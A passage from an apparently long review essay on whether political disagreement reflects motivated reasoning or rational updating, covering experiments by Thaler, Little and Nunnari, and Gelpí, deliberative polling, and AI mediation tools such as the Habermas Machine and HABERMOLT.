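Outside the laboratory, the gap between groups can grow over many years even as both move in the same direction. Coppock cites Pew Research Center polls in which support for same-sex marriage rose between 2001 and 2019 in all 25 groups tracked. Support rose by 28 percentage points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, which widened the gap between the parties by 12 points. Relative to its starting level, however, Republican support grew more (76% compared with 65%).

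The effects are also small, and they fade. Coppock estimates that the typical effect of an article or advertisement is about five percentage points, and that only a third to a half of it remains after ten days. But in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby report that five opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the effect lasted at least a month.

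People can think a study is terrible and still shift a little toward its conclusion, so parallel updating does not show that they judge evidence fairly. The 118 participants in the repeat of the 1979 experiment were as biased in their ratings as the original students. In Velez and Liu's first experiment, 25% of people's comments on unwelcome arguments were disparaging, compared with 9% of their comments on welcome ones, yet their attitudes did not harden. Coppock thinks theorists of motivated reasoning have confused disliking a message with being unmoved by it.

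### Replies from those who still find polarization

Some researchers still report backlash. Jack Zhou found in 2016 that some ways of presenting climate change pushed Republicans in the opposite direction from the one intended. According to Velez and Liu, such findings usually come from narrow groups with especially strong feelings. They are therefore compatible with Coppock's claim about what normally happens, but a small, passionate minority can matter a great deal in politics.

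In *Conversation Among Critics*, Little makes a more basic objection. In his experience, the mathematical models of motivated reasoning he has built often predict that bias will weaken the effect of evidence, but seldom that it will reverse it. If so, the absence of backlash is weak evidence that people are unbiased, and bias may be why the two sides don't converge. James Druckman adds that Coppock can't rule out motivated reasoning because he neither measured people's motives nor studied how they search for information.

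Two of the other critics, John Sides and Eunji Kim, worry about group cues. Kim thinks most persuasive messages now contain them, in which case the thesis leaves out a large part of politics. *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship* (2025) gives their concern some support. In it, Coppock reanalyzes other researchers' experiments and finds that a party's endorsement makes the party's supporters like a policy more and its opponents like it less.

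Abortion may be an example. In the 1970s and 1980s, Republicans and Democrats had almost the same average views on when it should be legal, but those averages have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock suggests that party cues could explain this, but so could people changing parties to match their views on abortion. The averages could then move apart without anyone changing their mind about abortion.

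Cues from party leaders don't always override arguments, though. In a 2023 study that Velez and Liu cite, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand told people that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message they were reading. The message persuaded them nearly as much as it would have without that cue.

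## Whether experiments can tell bias from rational updating

People can distrust a study because it conflicts with a belief they have good reason to hold, or because they don't want its conclusion to be true. Either way, they rate the study poorly and barely change their minds. This is an identification problem because both explanations predict the same behavior, so observing it can't show which is right.

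Suppose Nina and Sam both think a claim is 90% likely to be true, then read a study that finds it is false. A reliable study is right 90% of the time, and an unreliable one is right half the time. Nina has good reason to think this study has a 50% chance of being reliable. Sam knows more about the researchers and has good reason to put the chance at 75%, but he dislikes the finding, so he treats the study as if the chance were only 50%.

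| | Nina | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Prior for the claim | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Source trust their information supports | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Source trust they act on | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Posterior for the claim | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Posterior their information supports | 0.79 | 0.69 |

An experimenter who measured only their opinions would see both move from 0.90 to 0.79. Asking them to rate the study wouldn't distinguish them either. Nina's trust in the study falls to 0.26 after she reads the result, but would have risen to 0.62 if the result had agreed with her. So even without bias, she rates studies that agree with her far above those that don't, and Sam would give the same ratings.

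In 2019, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued that the evidence for motivated reasoning in research on climate change opinion fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but disagree about which evidence is credible. The two explanations are especially hard to separate in politics, because partisans usually want their existing beliefs to be true. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller quote Ditto and colleagues on this "deep entanglement between priors and desires".

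### Giving people their background beliefs

Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing a topic and telling people everything they need to know about it. Jern and colleagues did this with 417 people recruited online, who were told about a patient with one of four made-up diseases. Diseases L1 and L2 belonged to one class and Y1 and Y2 to another, and participants judged only which class the patient's disease was in. They saw a chart of how common each disease was, then two test results that contradicted each other.

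Suppose the chart gives probabilities of 0.05 for L1, 0.30 for L2, 0.25 for Y2 and 0.40 for Y1, so class Y starts at 0.65. (The participants' chart was more lopsided.) Each test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If one test indicates L1 and the other Y1, the L1 result is probably the mistake, because L1 is rare. The probability of class Y rises to 0.82. Someone with the mirror-image chart would become equally sure of class L, so the two people should polarize. If the tests instead indicate L2 and Y2, both should end up at 0.50 for each class.

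Jern and colleagues gave some participants test results that should have made them more certain, and gave others results that should have made them less certain. A control group saw results that named only the two classes and so cancelled out. Gelpí and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 314 Americans. The table covers participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate.

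| Share of participants | Jern and colleagues | Gelpí and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Became surer when they should have | 43% | 45% |
| Became surer in the control group | 22% | 31% |
| Became less sure when they should have | 63% | 53% |
| Became less sure in the control group | 39% | 28% |

Participants' reactions depended on what the chart and the tests implied. If they had always looked for support for their first opinion, they could have found it in any of the three groups. So some people do polarize for good reasons when they have no stake in the answer.

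Still, fewer than half became surer when they should have. In the original experiment, participants who did not have to choose between the tests most often became less sure after seeing the polarizing results. Gelpí and colleagues also found no clear difference in how far people moved after the polarizing and control results. Neither experiment can show whether the students in the 1979 death-penalty experiment, who arrived with their own beliefs and wishes, were reasoning in this way.

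### Messages that should teach people nothing

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) took the opposite approach, letting participants hold any background beliefs but sending them messages that gave a Bayesian no reason to trust one source over another.

In one question, participants learned that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama took office. They then guessed the rate for 2016, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. Next they saw a message, either that the true answer was greater than their guess or that it was less. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and they had to judge which.

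Someone who guesses 50, and thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below that, should expect each source to send "greater than" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives no evidence about which source sent it. This holds for both Republicans and Democrats, however different their guesses, because the message always refers to the person's own guess.

Thaler adds a third term to Bayes' rule to represent motivated reasoning:

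odds that the source is True News = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor is above 1 for a welcome message and below 1 for an unwelcome one. Since the likelihood ratio is 1, any systematic difference in trust between welcome and unwelcome messages should come from the motive factor.

Of the 987 people who passed the attention checks, 897 preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be from True News when it suited their party, with a margin of error of about 1 point. The bias appeared on eight of nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, trust was between the levels for welcome and unwelcome political messages. A replication a year later confirmed the main results.

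Half the participants could revise their guesses after seeing the message. They followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones, and followed messages that moved them away from the average guess more often than messages that moved them toward it. This suggests that motives can make people diverge even when the message gives them no reason to.

The bias is modest, though. The averages imply trust of about 62% in welcome messages and 53% in unwelcome ones. A single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 could produce that difference.

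Another explanation doesn't involve motives. People may guess hastily, then think harder when the message appears and realize that their considered opinion is closer to their party's. A welcome message would then seem more likely to be true. Thaler replies that people spent about the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages (14.6 and 14.8 seconds). But similar times don't rule this out, because both kinds of message could prompt the same amount of extra thought.

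### Changing the order of the evidence

Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that real political information rarely resembles Thaler's messages. They wanted a test that worked with ordinary arguments, for which nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio.

One way to tell bias from rational updating is to vary the order of the evidence, which makes no difference to a Bayesian's final belief. Multiplying the odds by 4 and then by one-half gives the same result as multiplying by one-half and then by 4. But if learning that your party supports a proposal makes you dismiss later arguments against it, the endorsement should have more effect when it comes before those arguments than when it comes after.

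In the first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans evaluated six real ballot propositions, including a 2024 proposal for ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Each proposition had supporters and opponents in both parties, so Little and Nunnari could truthfully show some participants two Democratic supporters and two Republican opponents, and show others the reverse. Participants also read a reason for or against the proposition, either before or after the endorsements.

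Many of the usual signs of motivated reasoning appeared. People rated reasons that matched their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale. An endorsement from their own party affected their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. But people who sincerely think their party supports better policies would react the same way. The order made no detectable difference, including among strong partisans.

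The second study removed the party endorsements and randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposition. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if assigned to argue for it than against it. Among those who knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. Background beliefs can't explain these differences, because the sides were random. Little and Nunnari suggest that people pay more attention to information they can use in their argument, though their planned test of memory found only a small and statistically insignificant effect.

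Little and Nunnari's experiment comes close to a test that many researchers want. Merola writes in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that most scholars now agree an experiment must change people's motives directly, but that nobody had yet done so cleanly. Little and Nunnari changed people's wish to make a good case, which is a different motive from party loyalty.

The lack of an order effect in the first study also doesn't rule out bias. If party loyalty had already shaped people's opinions before the experiment, they could still react to new information in a perfectly Bayesian way, and the order in which they received it would not matter. Little and Nunnari acknowledge that their test can't detect that kind of bias.

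Thaler found partisan bias, but Little and Nunnari did not in their first study, perhaps because the topics differed. Thaler asked about crime under Obama, which is a matter of party pride, while Little and Nunnari asked about ranked-choice voting, which divides politicians within each party.

### Measuring beliefs and wishes separately

Another approach is to ask people separately what they believe and what they want. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of a made-up study of the policy. Some knew what the study had found, and others did not.

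The people who didn't know the result provide a baseline, since their beliefs and wishes couldn't make it seem suspicious. Celniker and Ditto found that both beliefs and wishes contributed to bias in the ratings. But someone may believe a policy works because they like it, or like it because they believe it works, so measuring them separately doesn't fully separate their causes. Asking people how much they trust a source has the same weakness, as Sam's case shows.

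*Bayesian or biased?*, by Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, compares people's political beliefs after they received new information with the beliefs an unbiased Bayesian would hold. People who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian beliefs, and there was little evidence that they were more politically biased. This is further evidence against the idea that skilled reasoners are better at fooling themselves, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning in general.

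### Limited attention and a personal cost

Another possibility, besides bias and ideal Bayesian reasoning, is that people reason sensibly but can't keep many guesses in mind at once. Psychologists call this resource-rational thinking. Gelpí and colleagues built computer models of people who consider 2, 10 or 100 guesses at a time, drop unlikely guesses and sometimes try new ones. In some versions, the new guesses favored the answer the person wanted.

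In a repeat of the disease experiment, the two-guess model fitted people's answers about nine times better than the ideal Bayesian model did, and it polarized less. If both diseases a person has in mind belong to the same class, the tests can't change their opinion about the class until they think of another disease. Limited attention therefore kept people closer together when ideal reasoners would have moved apart.

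The second experiment, with 1,206 Americans, added a motive. Participants read about a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake, that might have human or natural causes. For half of them, one type of cause would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. They rated how much the responses to the problem would affect them, gave an initial opinion, and then saw two conflicting test results.

The threat of higher taxes made the problem feel more personal but had no clear effect on how people revised their opinions. The two-guess model without motives again fitted best, at least 200 times better than any model that included them. This is evidence against the kind of wishful thinking that Gelpí and colleagues modeled, though an imaginary tax may be a much weaker motive than a lifetime of party loyalty.

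Motives may have influenced people's views before the test results arrived. People who felt more affected tended to start out surer of their opinion when taxes were at stake, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. They started out less sure when no taxes were at stake. Liberals and moderates were also more inclined to blame human activity for the acidity than the chart warranted.

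Gelpí and colleagues suggest that a personal stake changes which beliefs people consult. They call this finding preliminary because they hadn't expected it. A personal stake could widen a disagreement if two people remember opposing things, or narrow it if they remember the same things. When taxes were at stake, people who felt more affected moved toward the answer that would cost them money, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce.

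### What would change each side's mind

Rational updating could not explain it if people who agreed about everything relevant to a study's reliability still trusted the study more when they liked its conclusion. Thaler's experiment comes close to showing that people do this, and Little and Nunnari's second study shows that a randomly assigned motive can change what people conclude from the same information. These results make it hard to argue that motives never matter.

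Those who explain political disagreements over new evidence by motivated reasoning would have to abandon that explanation if the disagreements disappeared once people shared the same background beliefs, and if changing what people wanted to be true made no difference. Gelpí and colleagues' second experiment provides some evidence of this, but nobody has shown it for the issues people care about most.

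A more direct test would be for an auditor to show both Nina and Sam that three-quarters of studies like this one are reliable. Nina should then drop from 0.79 to 0.69. Sam already had equally good information, so he has no new reason to move, and if he stays at 0.79, he reveals his bias.

Even a perfect experiment would not settle the whole dispute. As Hutmacher and colleagues point out, an experiment can show whether people judge a study more harshly when it contradicts their beliefs, but not whether they should.

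The answer also affects what might bring people together. The audit would help Nina, who lacks information about the source. If most people are like her, clearer evidence and sources that both sides trust should work. Hutmacher and colleagues cite studies in which information changed people's beliefs, especially when scientists clearly agreed.

If more people are like Sam, it may work better to make the conclusion less threatening, for instance by presenting climate policy to religious conservatives as a way to protect God's creation. Little and Nunnari's results suggest that it may help to let people read the evidence before they have a side to defend. Paying for accuracy may not be enough. Thaler's participants had a better chance of winning a $10 bonus if they judged the messages accurately, but they still favored their own party.

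## What group discussion does, with and without an AI mediator

In most of the experiments so far, each person read the evidence alone. In a discussion, people also get evidence from each other. They hear arguments that no experimenter chose, and the fact that someone holds an opinion may itself be a reason to take it seriously.

When people who already agree talk to each other, they tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking among themselves. Group polarization differs from belief polarization in that it happens within a single group. But if two opposed groups each talk only among themselves, the distance between them grows.

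### When like-minded people talk

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The participants met in small groups with people from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative.

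Opinions within the groups also became more alike, even when people gave them anonymously, so they weren't just going along with the group in public. An observer who visited only Boulder would have seen discussion producing agreement. Someone who compared the two cities would have seen it pulling them apart. (The experiment was small, with only five groups in each city.)

Sunstein's explanation has two parts, as Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe it in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021). The first is that members of a like-minded group know more arguments for their own side than for the other. Suppose five opponents of a policy each know two arguments against it that the others haven't thought of, and they all know the same argument in favor. After they talk, each knows ten arguments against the policy and still only one for it. The second is social comparison,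 in which people notice where their friends and allies stand and shift their views to fit in.

The lopsided supply can have an effect even if nobody reasons badly. It also meant that the two Colorado cities were responding to different evidence. Their division looks more like the result of the selective search that Taber and Lodge observed than like the two doctors' disagreement over one test result.

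Glaeser and Sunstein, in *Extremism and Social Learning*, accept that group polarization can be rational but think it often isn't. Suppose five people start with even odds on a claim, and each then finds a piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises their probability to 0.67. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, pooling them raises the odds to 32 to 1, and everyone should move to 0.97. But if they all read the same newspaper article, they have only one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 0.67.

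Glaeser and Sunstein call people who shift their views too far in such cases "Credulous Bayesians", because they don't adjust enough for the peculiarities of their situation. People can easily make the same mistake in a group chosen for its shared views, since its members were bound to agree. Any group that talks before deciding runs this risk, including a panel of judges discussing an AI debate.

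### A mixed group with balanced information

Deliberative polls are designed to remove both of Sunstein's causes. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in moderated small groups, and survey them again. For America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 registered voters from around the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same times, but had no briefing or organized discussion.

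The participants considered 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They talked in randomly assigned groups of about 13, which ensured a mixture of views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor) before and after the weekend.

Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most people in each party leaned the same way as its most extreme members. The table gives five examples.

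| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Give aid to Central America | 7.45, 7.19 | 3.77, 4.73 | 3.68, 2.46 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.93, 9.06 | 3.72, 4.54 | 5.21, 4.52 |
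| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08, 7.94 | 3.49, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that the parties moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals after deliberation. The gap on the Green New Deal grew slightly, but that could easily be chance. Affective polarization also fell by a large amount.

On four of the five polarized immigration proposals, including the first two in the table, the parties updated in parallel, moving in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. The gap narrowed because Republicans moved further, perhaps partly because Democrats who began at 8.74 out of 10 had little room to move up. On the economy, opinion moved mainly to the right, and Democratic support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth fell by as much as 40 percentage points.

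People with the strongest views moved a long way too. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 gave it 6.49 on average after the weekend. Some of this change might have happened without discussion, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the control group's answers hardly changed overall.

Ten months later, however, participants had moved considerably back toward their original policy positions, and the remaining change seemed to disappear when Fishkin and colleagues compared them with the control group. The difference in voting intentions lasted longer. A year after the event, participants favored Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement. The effect is surprisingly large for one weekend, especially since the changes in policy views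 had mostly faded.

### Why the results differed

The Dallas weekend differed from the Colorado experiment in ways that match Sunstein's two causes. Mixed groups and balanced briefings gave people arguments they would not have heard from their own side. Trained moderators gave no hint of their own views and made sure the groups covered both sides. Participants also faced less pressure to conform, because they gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires and never voted as a group. In Colorado, the researchers asked each group to reach a consensus if it could.

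These features explain why discussion might not drive people apart, but not why it should bring them together. Fishkin and colleagues argue that partisans have mostly heard their own side's arguments before the discussion, so they learn more from the other side's. The researchers also expect people to care more about accuracy when they have to give reasons and feel that their opinion counts. Their account fits Benoît and Dubra's prediction that a mixed set of unfamiliar arguments should not polarize a population.

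Neither experiment varied these features one at a time. The Dallas control group got nothing, so comparing it with the participants shows only the effect of the whole weekend. Fishkin and colleagues do cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. They also worry that information alone would backfire among partisans, but later researchers have mostly failed to find backfire, so this is a weaker reason for adding discussion.

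### How the Habermas Machine works

Deliberative polls are slow and expensive, and a human mediator can work with only a limited number of people. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator they had built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

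The participants never talk to each other. They work in groups of about five, and a round on one question takes around 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately writes a short paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it, for instance on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes many candidate statements on behalf of the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, using what that person wrote.
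4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election, and shows the group a few of the resulting statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system writes revised statements that take account of the critiques. The participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

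The election pushes the system toward compromise. Suppose five people consider three statements about the voting age. Statement A would lower it to 16, B would keep it at 18, and C would try 16 in local elections first.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |

C beats both A and B by three votes to two, so it wins even though it is only one person's favorite. If that person preferred A to C, A would beat both of the others and the group's statement would be the majority's view. So a compromise can win only if some of the majority prefer it. The voting rule also stops several near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

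### What the trials found

The trials involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to be the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statements. The other members still chose the machine's statement 56% of the time.

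The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. In other trials, people preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, 245 people ranked revised statements higher when the machine had seen their critiques than when it hadn't, so they didn't prefer the revisions just because they had put more work into them.

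To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked people before and after the session whether they agreed with a fixed position, such as "Taxes are too high". They subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 60 percentage points, and a unanimous group scores 100.

Across three samples totaling 1,692 people, the score rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching to the majority side usually raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every five discussions. In the first sample, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

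Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statements. Their scores didn't change, so seeing a range of opinions was not enough to reduce division. However, the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI. In an unplanned analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement had won.

The score rises whenever a group becomes more lopsided, so group polarization can also raise it. People tended to move toward the majority. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. If a group leaning toward lowering the voting age and a group leaning against it both became unanimous, both scores would rise even though the groups had moved apart.

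A virtual citizens' assembly provides some evidence that this isn't what happened. Tessler and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 200 people from the UK, and every group discussed the same nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in a consistent direction across the groups. For instance, the share of people who wanted to reduce the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Tessler and colleagues treated this analysis as exploratory. The assembly also differed from a deliberative poll in more than its use of a machine as moderator, because it had no briefings or expert testimony.

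### Agreement on a statement and agreement in belief

People can endorse a joint statement without changing their minds. In the voting-age example, all five might accept statement C as a fair compromise and still hold their original views.

This seems to have happened often in the trials. In 60% of cases, participants said their view had not changed. In 67%, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. These figures add up to 127%, so participants gave both answers in at least 27% of cases. These people may have found a better way to put what they already thought, or a position they could accept.

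The eight-point rise is better evidence that people changed their beliefs, because they were rating a fixed position rather than the machine's statement. Even so, someone who moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" about taxes may have changed their mind about the facts or about what matters, or may just be using the scale differently.

People can understand the other side better without changing their own views, as when someone learns exactly why others want to keep the voting age at 18 but remains just as sure that they are wrong. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that participants in the 2024 trials often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But people can easily overestimate how well they understand an opponent. A stricter test would be to have participants state the other side's reasons and have people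 on that side mark the answers.

### Is the agreement only vague wording?

A mediator designed to maximize endorsement can gain it by avoiding specifics. Five people could all accept that their country should "treat refugees fairly and keep its borders secure" and still disagree about every refugee policy. Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, warn in their 2026 review that a version for very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

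They reply that this didn't happen in small groups. In the 2024 trials, 155 outside raters judged the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. That is reassuring, but the mediators were amateurs, and a statement can be more informative than theirs and still be too vague to act on. The raters saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized people's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

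A separate analysis of the wording suggests that the AI mediator took dissent into account. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the statements revised after people wrote critiques.

The best reply to the worry about vague wording is that vagueness could explain why people endorsed the joint statement, but not why their answers about a fixed position moved closer together. This reply is incomplete, because a position such as "Taxes are too high" is itself fairly vague.

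The developers also question whether people need to agree fully. They say a group may endorse a statement because it gives a fair account of a "settled disagreement". In the review, they define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A good statement might therefore list what the group agrees on and what it still disputes, which could be very useful to a committee without changing what anyone believes.

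Other critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that a machine that optimizes for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, which does not make consensus the aim of deliberation. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. The developers accept part of this criticism, saying that people who never meet may not build trust or empathy, and that a policy everyone supports in principle can fail without trust.

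Pol.is, an online system for large groups, avoids the problem by not writing a joint statement. People submit short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups people who vote alike. This shows where opinion is divided and which statements have support across the groups. Its weakness, according to the 2026 review, is that it makes little use of the reasons behind people's votes.

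The review suggests another way to handle large numbers of people. A thousand residents could split into 100 tables of ten, and the machine could write a statement for each table. It would then merge the statements of ten tables at a time, and merge the ten results into one. People could check the statements at every level, which would be easier than checking one summary of a thousand opinions. But nobody has shown that this works, and each merge could lose detail.

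### Using AI to prepare people for a discussion

An AI system can also help people think before they talk to each other. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) reports a trial of this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed public broadcasting, Medicaid work requirements or police use of live facial recognition.

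Everyone first read a short neutral briefing. One group then spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not push them toward a conclusion. A second group answered similar questions in writing, without the chatbot, and a third watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text with two other people from their own group.

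Li and colleagues scored the discussions on a standard index of quality, which includes giving reasons, respecting counterarguments and trying to find agreement. The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, which means that about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. The improvement came from groups whose members disagreed at the start, while the chatbot made no clear difference in one-sided groups.

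The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might be biased toward the kind of talk that its own questions encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against those of another Google model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and found the scores reliable.

Just before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for their opponents (0.15 standard deviations) and a slightly better understanding of their reasons (0.17) than people who had reflected in writing. After the discussion, most differences between the conditions had disappeared, but the difference in empathy remained. Reflecting in writing left people with slightly more extreme positions than watching the video did. This fits Kuhn and Lao's suggestion that merely thinking about a topic can change attitudes.

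Li and colleagues also tracked people's opinions on a seven-point scale.

| | Chatbot | Writing | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Average change over the whole session | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Fall in the distance between a group's most extreme opinions during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The chatbot led people to reconsider earlier, but it did not make them change more overall. Li and colleagues suggest that it may help groups reach a deeper consensus, because the groups that used it converged most, but they don't report a test of whether the three figures in the bottom row differ by more than chance. The trial is therefore good evidence that the chatbot improved the discussion, but weak evidence that it brought people's beliefs closer together.

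Opinions in the video groups converged even though participants had no moderator, experts or AI help, only a short briefing and a chat with two other people. In the Habermas Machine trials, people who read each other's opinions but couldn't reply did not converge. The measures and topics were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but being able to reply may matter.

People can benefit from a group with mixed opinions only if they stay in it. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, let 711 people move freely between small chat rooms as they discussed a controversial topic. Some received AI suggestions that helped them express their own views, and others received suggestions that also took account of the rest of the group's views. Sorting by opinion decreased over time with the second kind of suggestion, but not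 with the first.

Many participants used few or none of the suggestions, but conversations still became more positive when the AI considered everyone's views. Telling people to communicate this way, without giving suggestions, had no detectable effect on how they sorted themselves. Huq and colleagues measured who talked to whom but did not measure whether beliefs converged.

### When AI representatives deliberate for people

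*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets AI agents take part on people's behalf. On its public website, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. It then regularly looks for open discussions and joins those it judges it knows enough about. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other agents have proposed. A voting rule like the Habermas Machine's picks the winning statement.

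Users can correct their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. Each week, they also get an email about something their agent has done that may misrepresent them. But users may not know about most of the discussions their agents join. The agents can therefore reach a consensus without any person having changed their mind, understood an opponent or read the statement.

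The agents may also agree with each other more than their users do. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words.

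Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on their own systems produced opinions that were just as alike. Low and colleagues think the opinions may reflect the language models' own tendencies instead of the users' views. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, though, and people who complete an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

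Habermolt also provides some evidence about vague wording. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement across ten discussions. Two language models judged whether the agents would recognize the statements as their own and whether a policymaker could act on them. No method did best on both criteria.

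## The case that AI advice brings people together

Some writers think AI advisors could narrow disagreement too, even though people consult them alone. Millions of people now question the same few chatbots. If the chatbots give everyone much the same answer, and that answer follows expert opinion, users on both sides of an issue should drift toward it.

In *Pro-social media*, the journalist Dylan Matthews compares chatbots to American television in the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three network newscasts. Social media broke up that shared audience by choosing different material for each user. Matthews argues that a chatbot behaves "basically the same way for everyone" until a user gives it some context, because AI companies train their models in similar ways on very similar text.

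Matthews's main example is the shooting of Renee Good by an immigration agent in Minneapolis. Elon Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. Users of X asked Grok, the chatbot built by Musk's company, and it answered that she hadn't. Matthews says Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) describes a study of over 1.6 million fact-checking requests that people on X sent to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Grok, when accessed through its developer interface, agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

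### Why the answers might follow the experts

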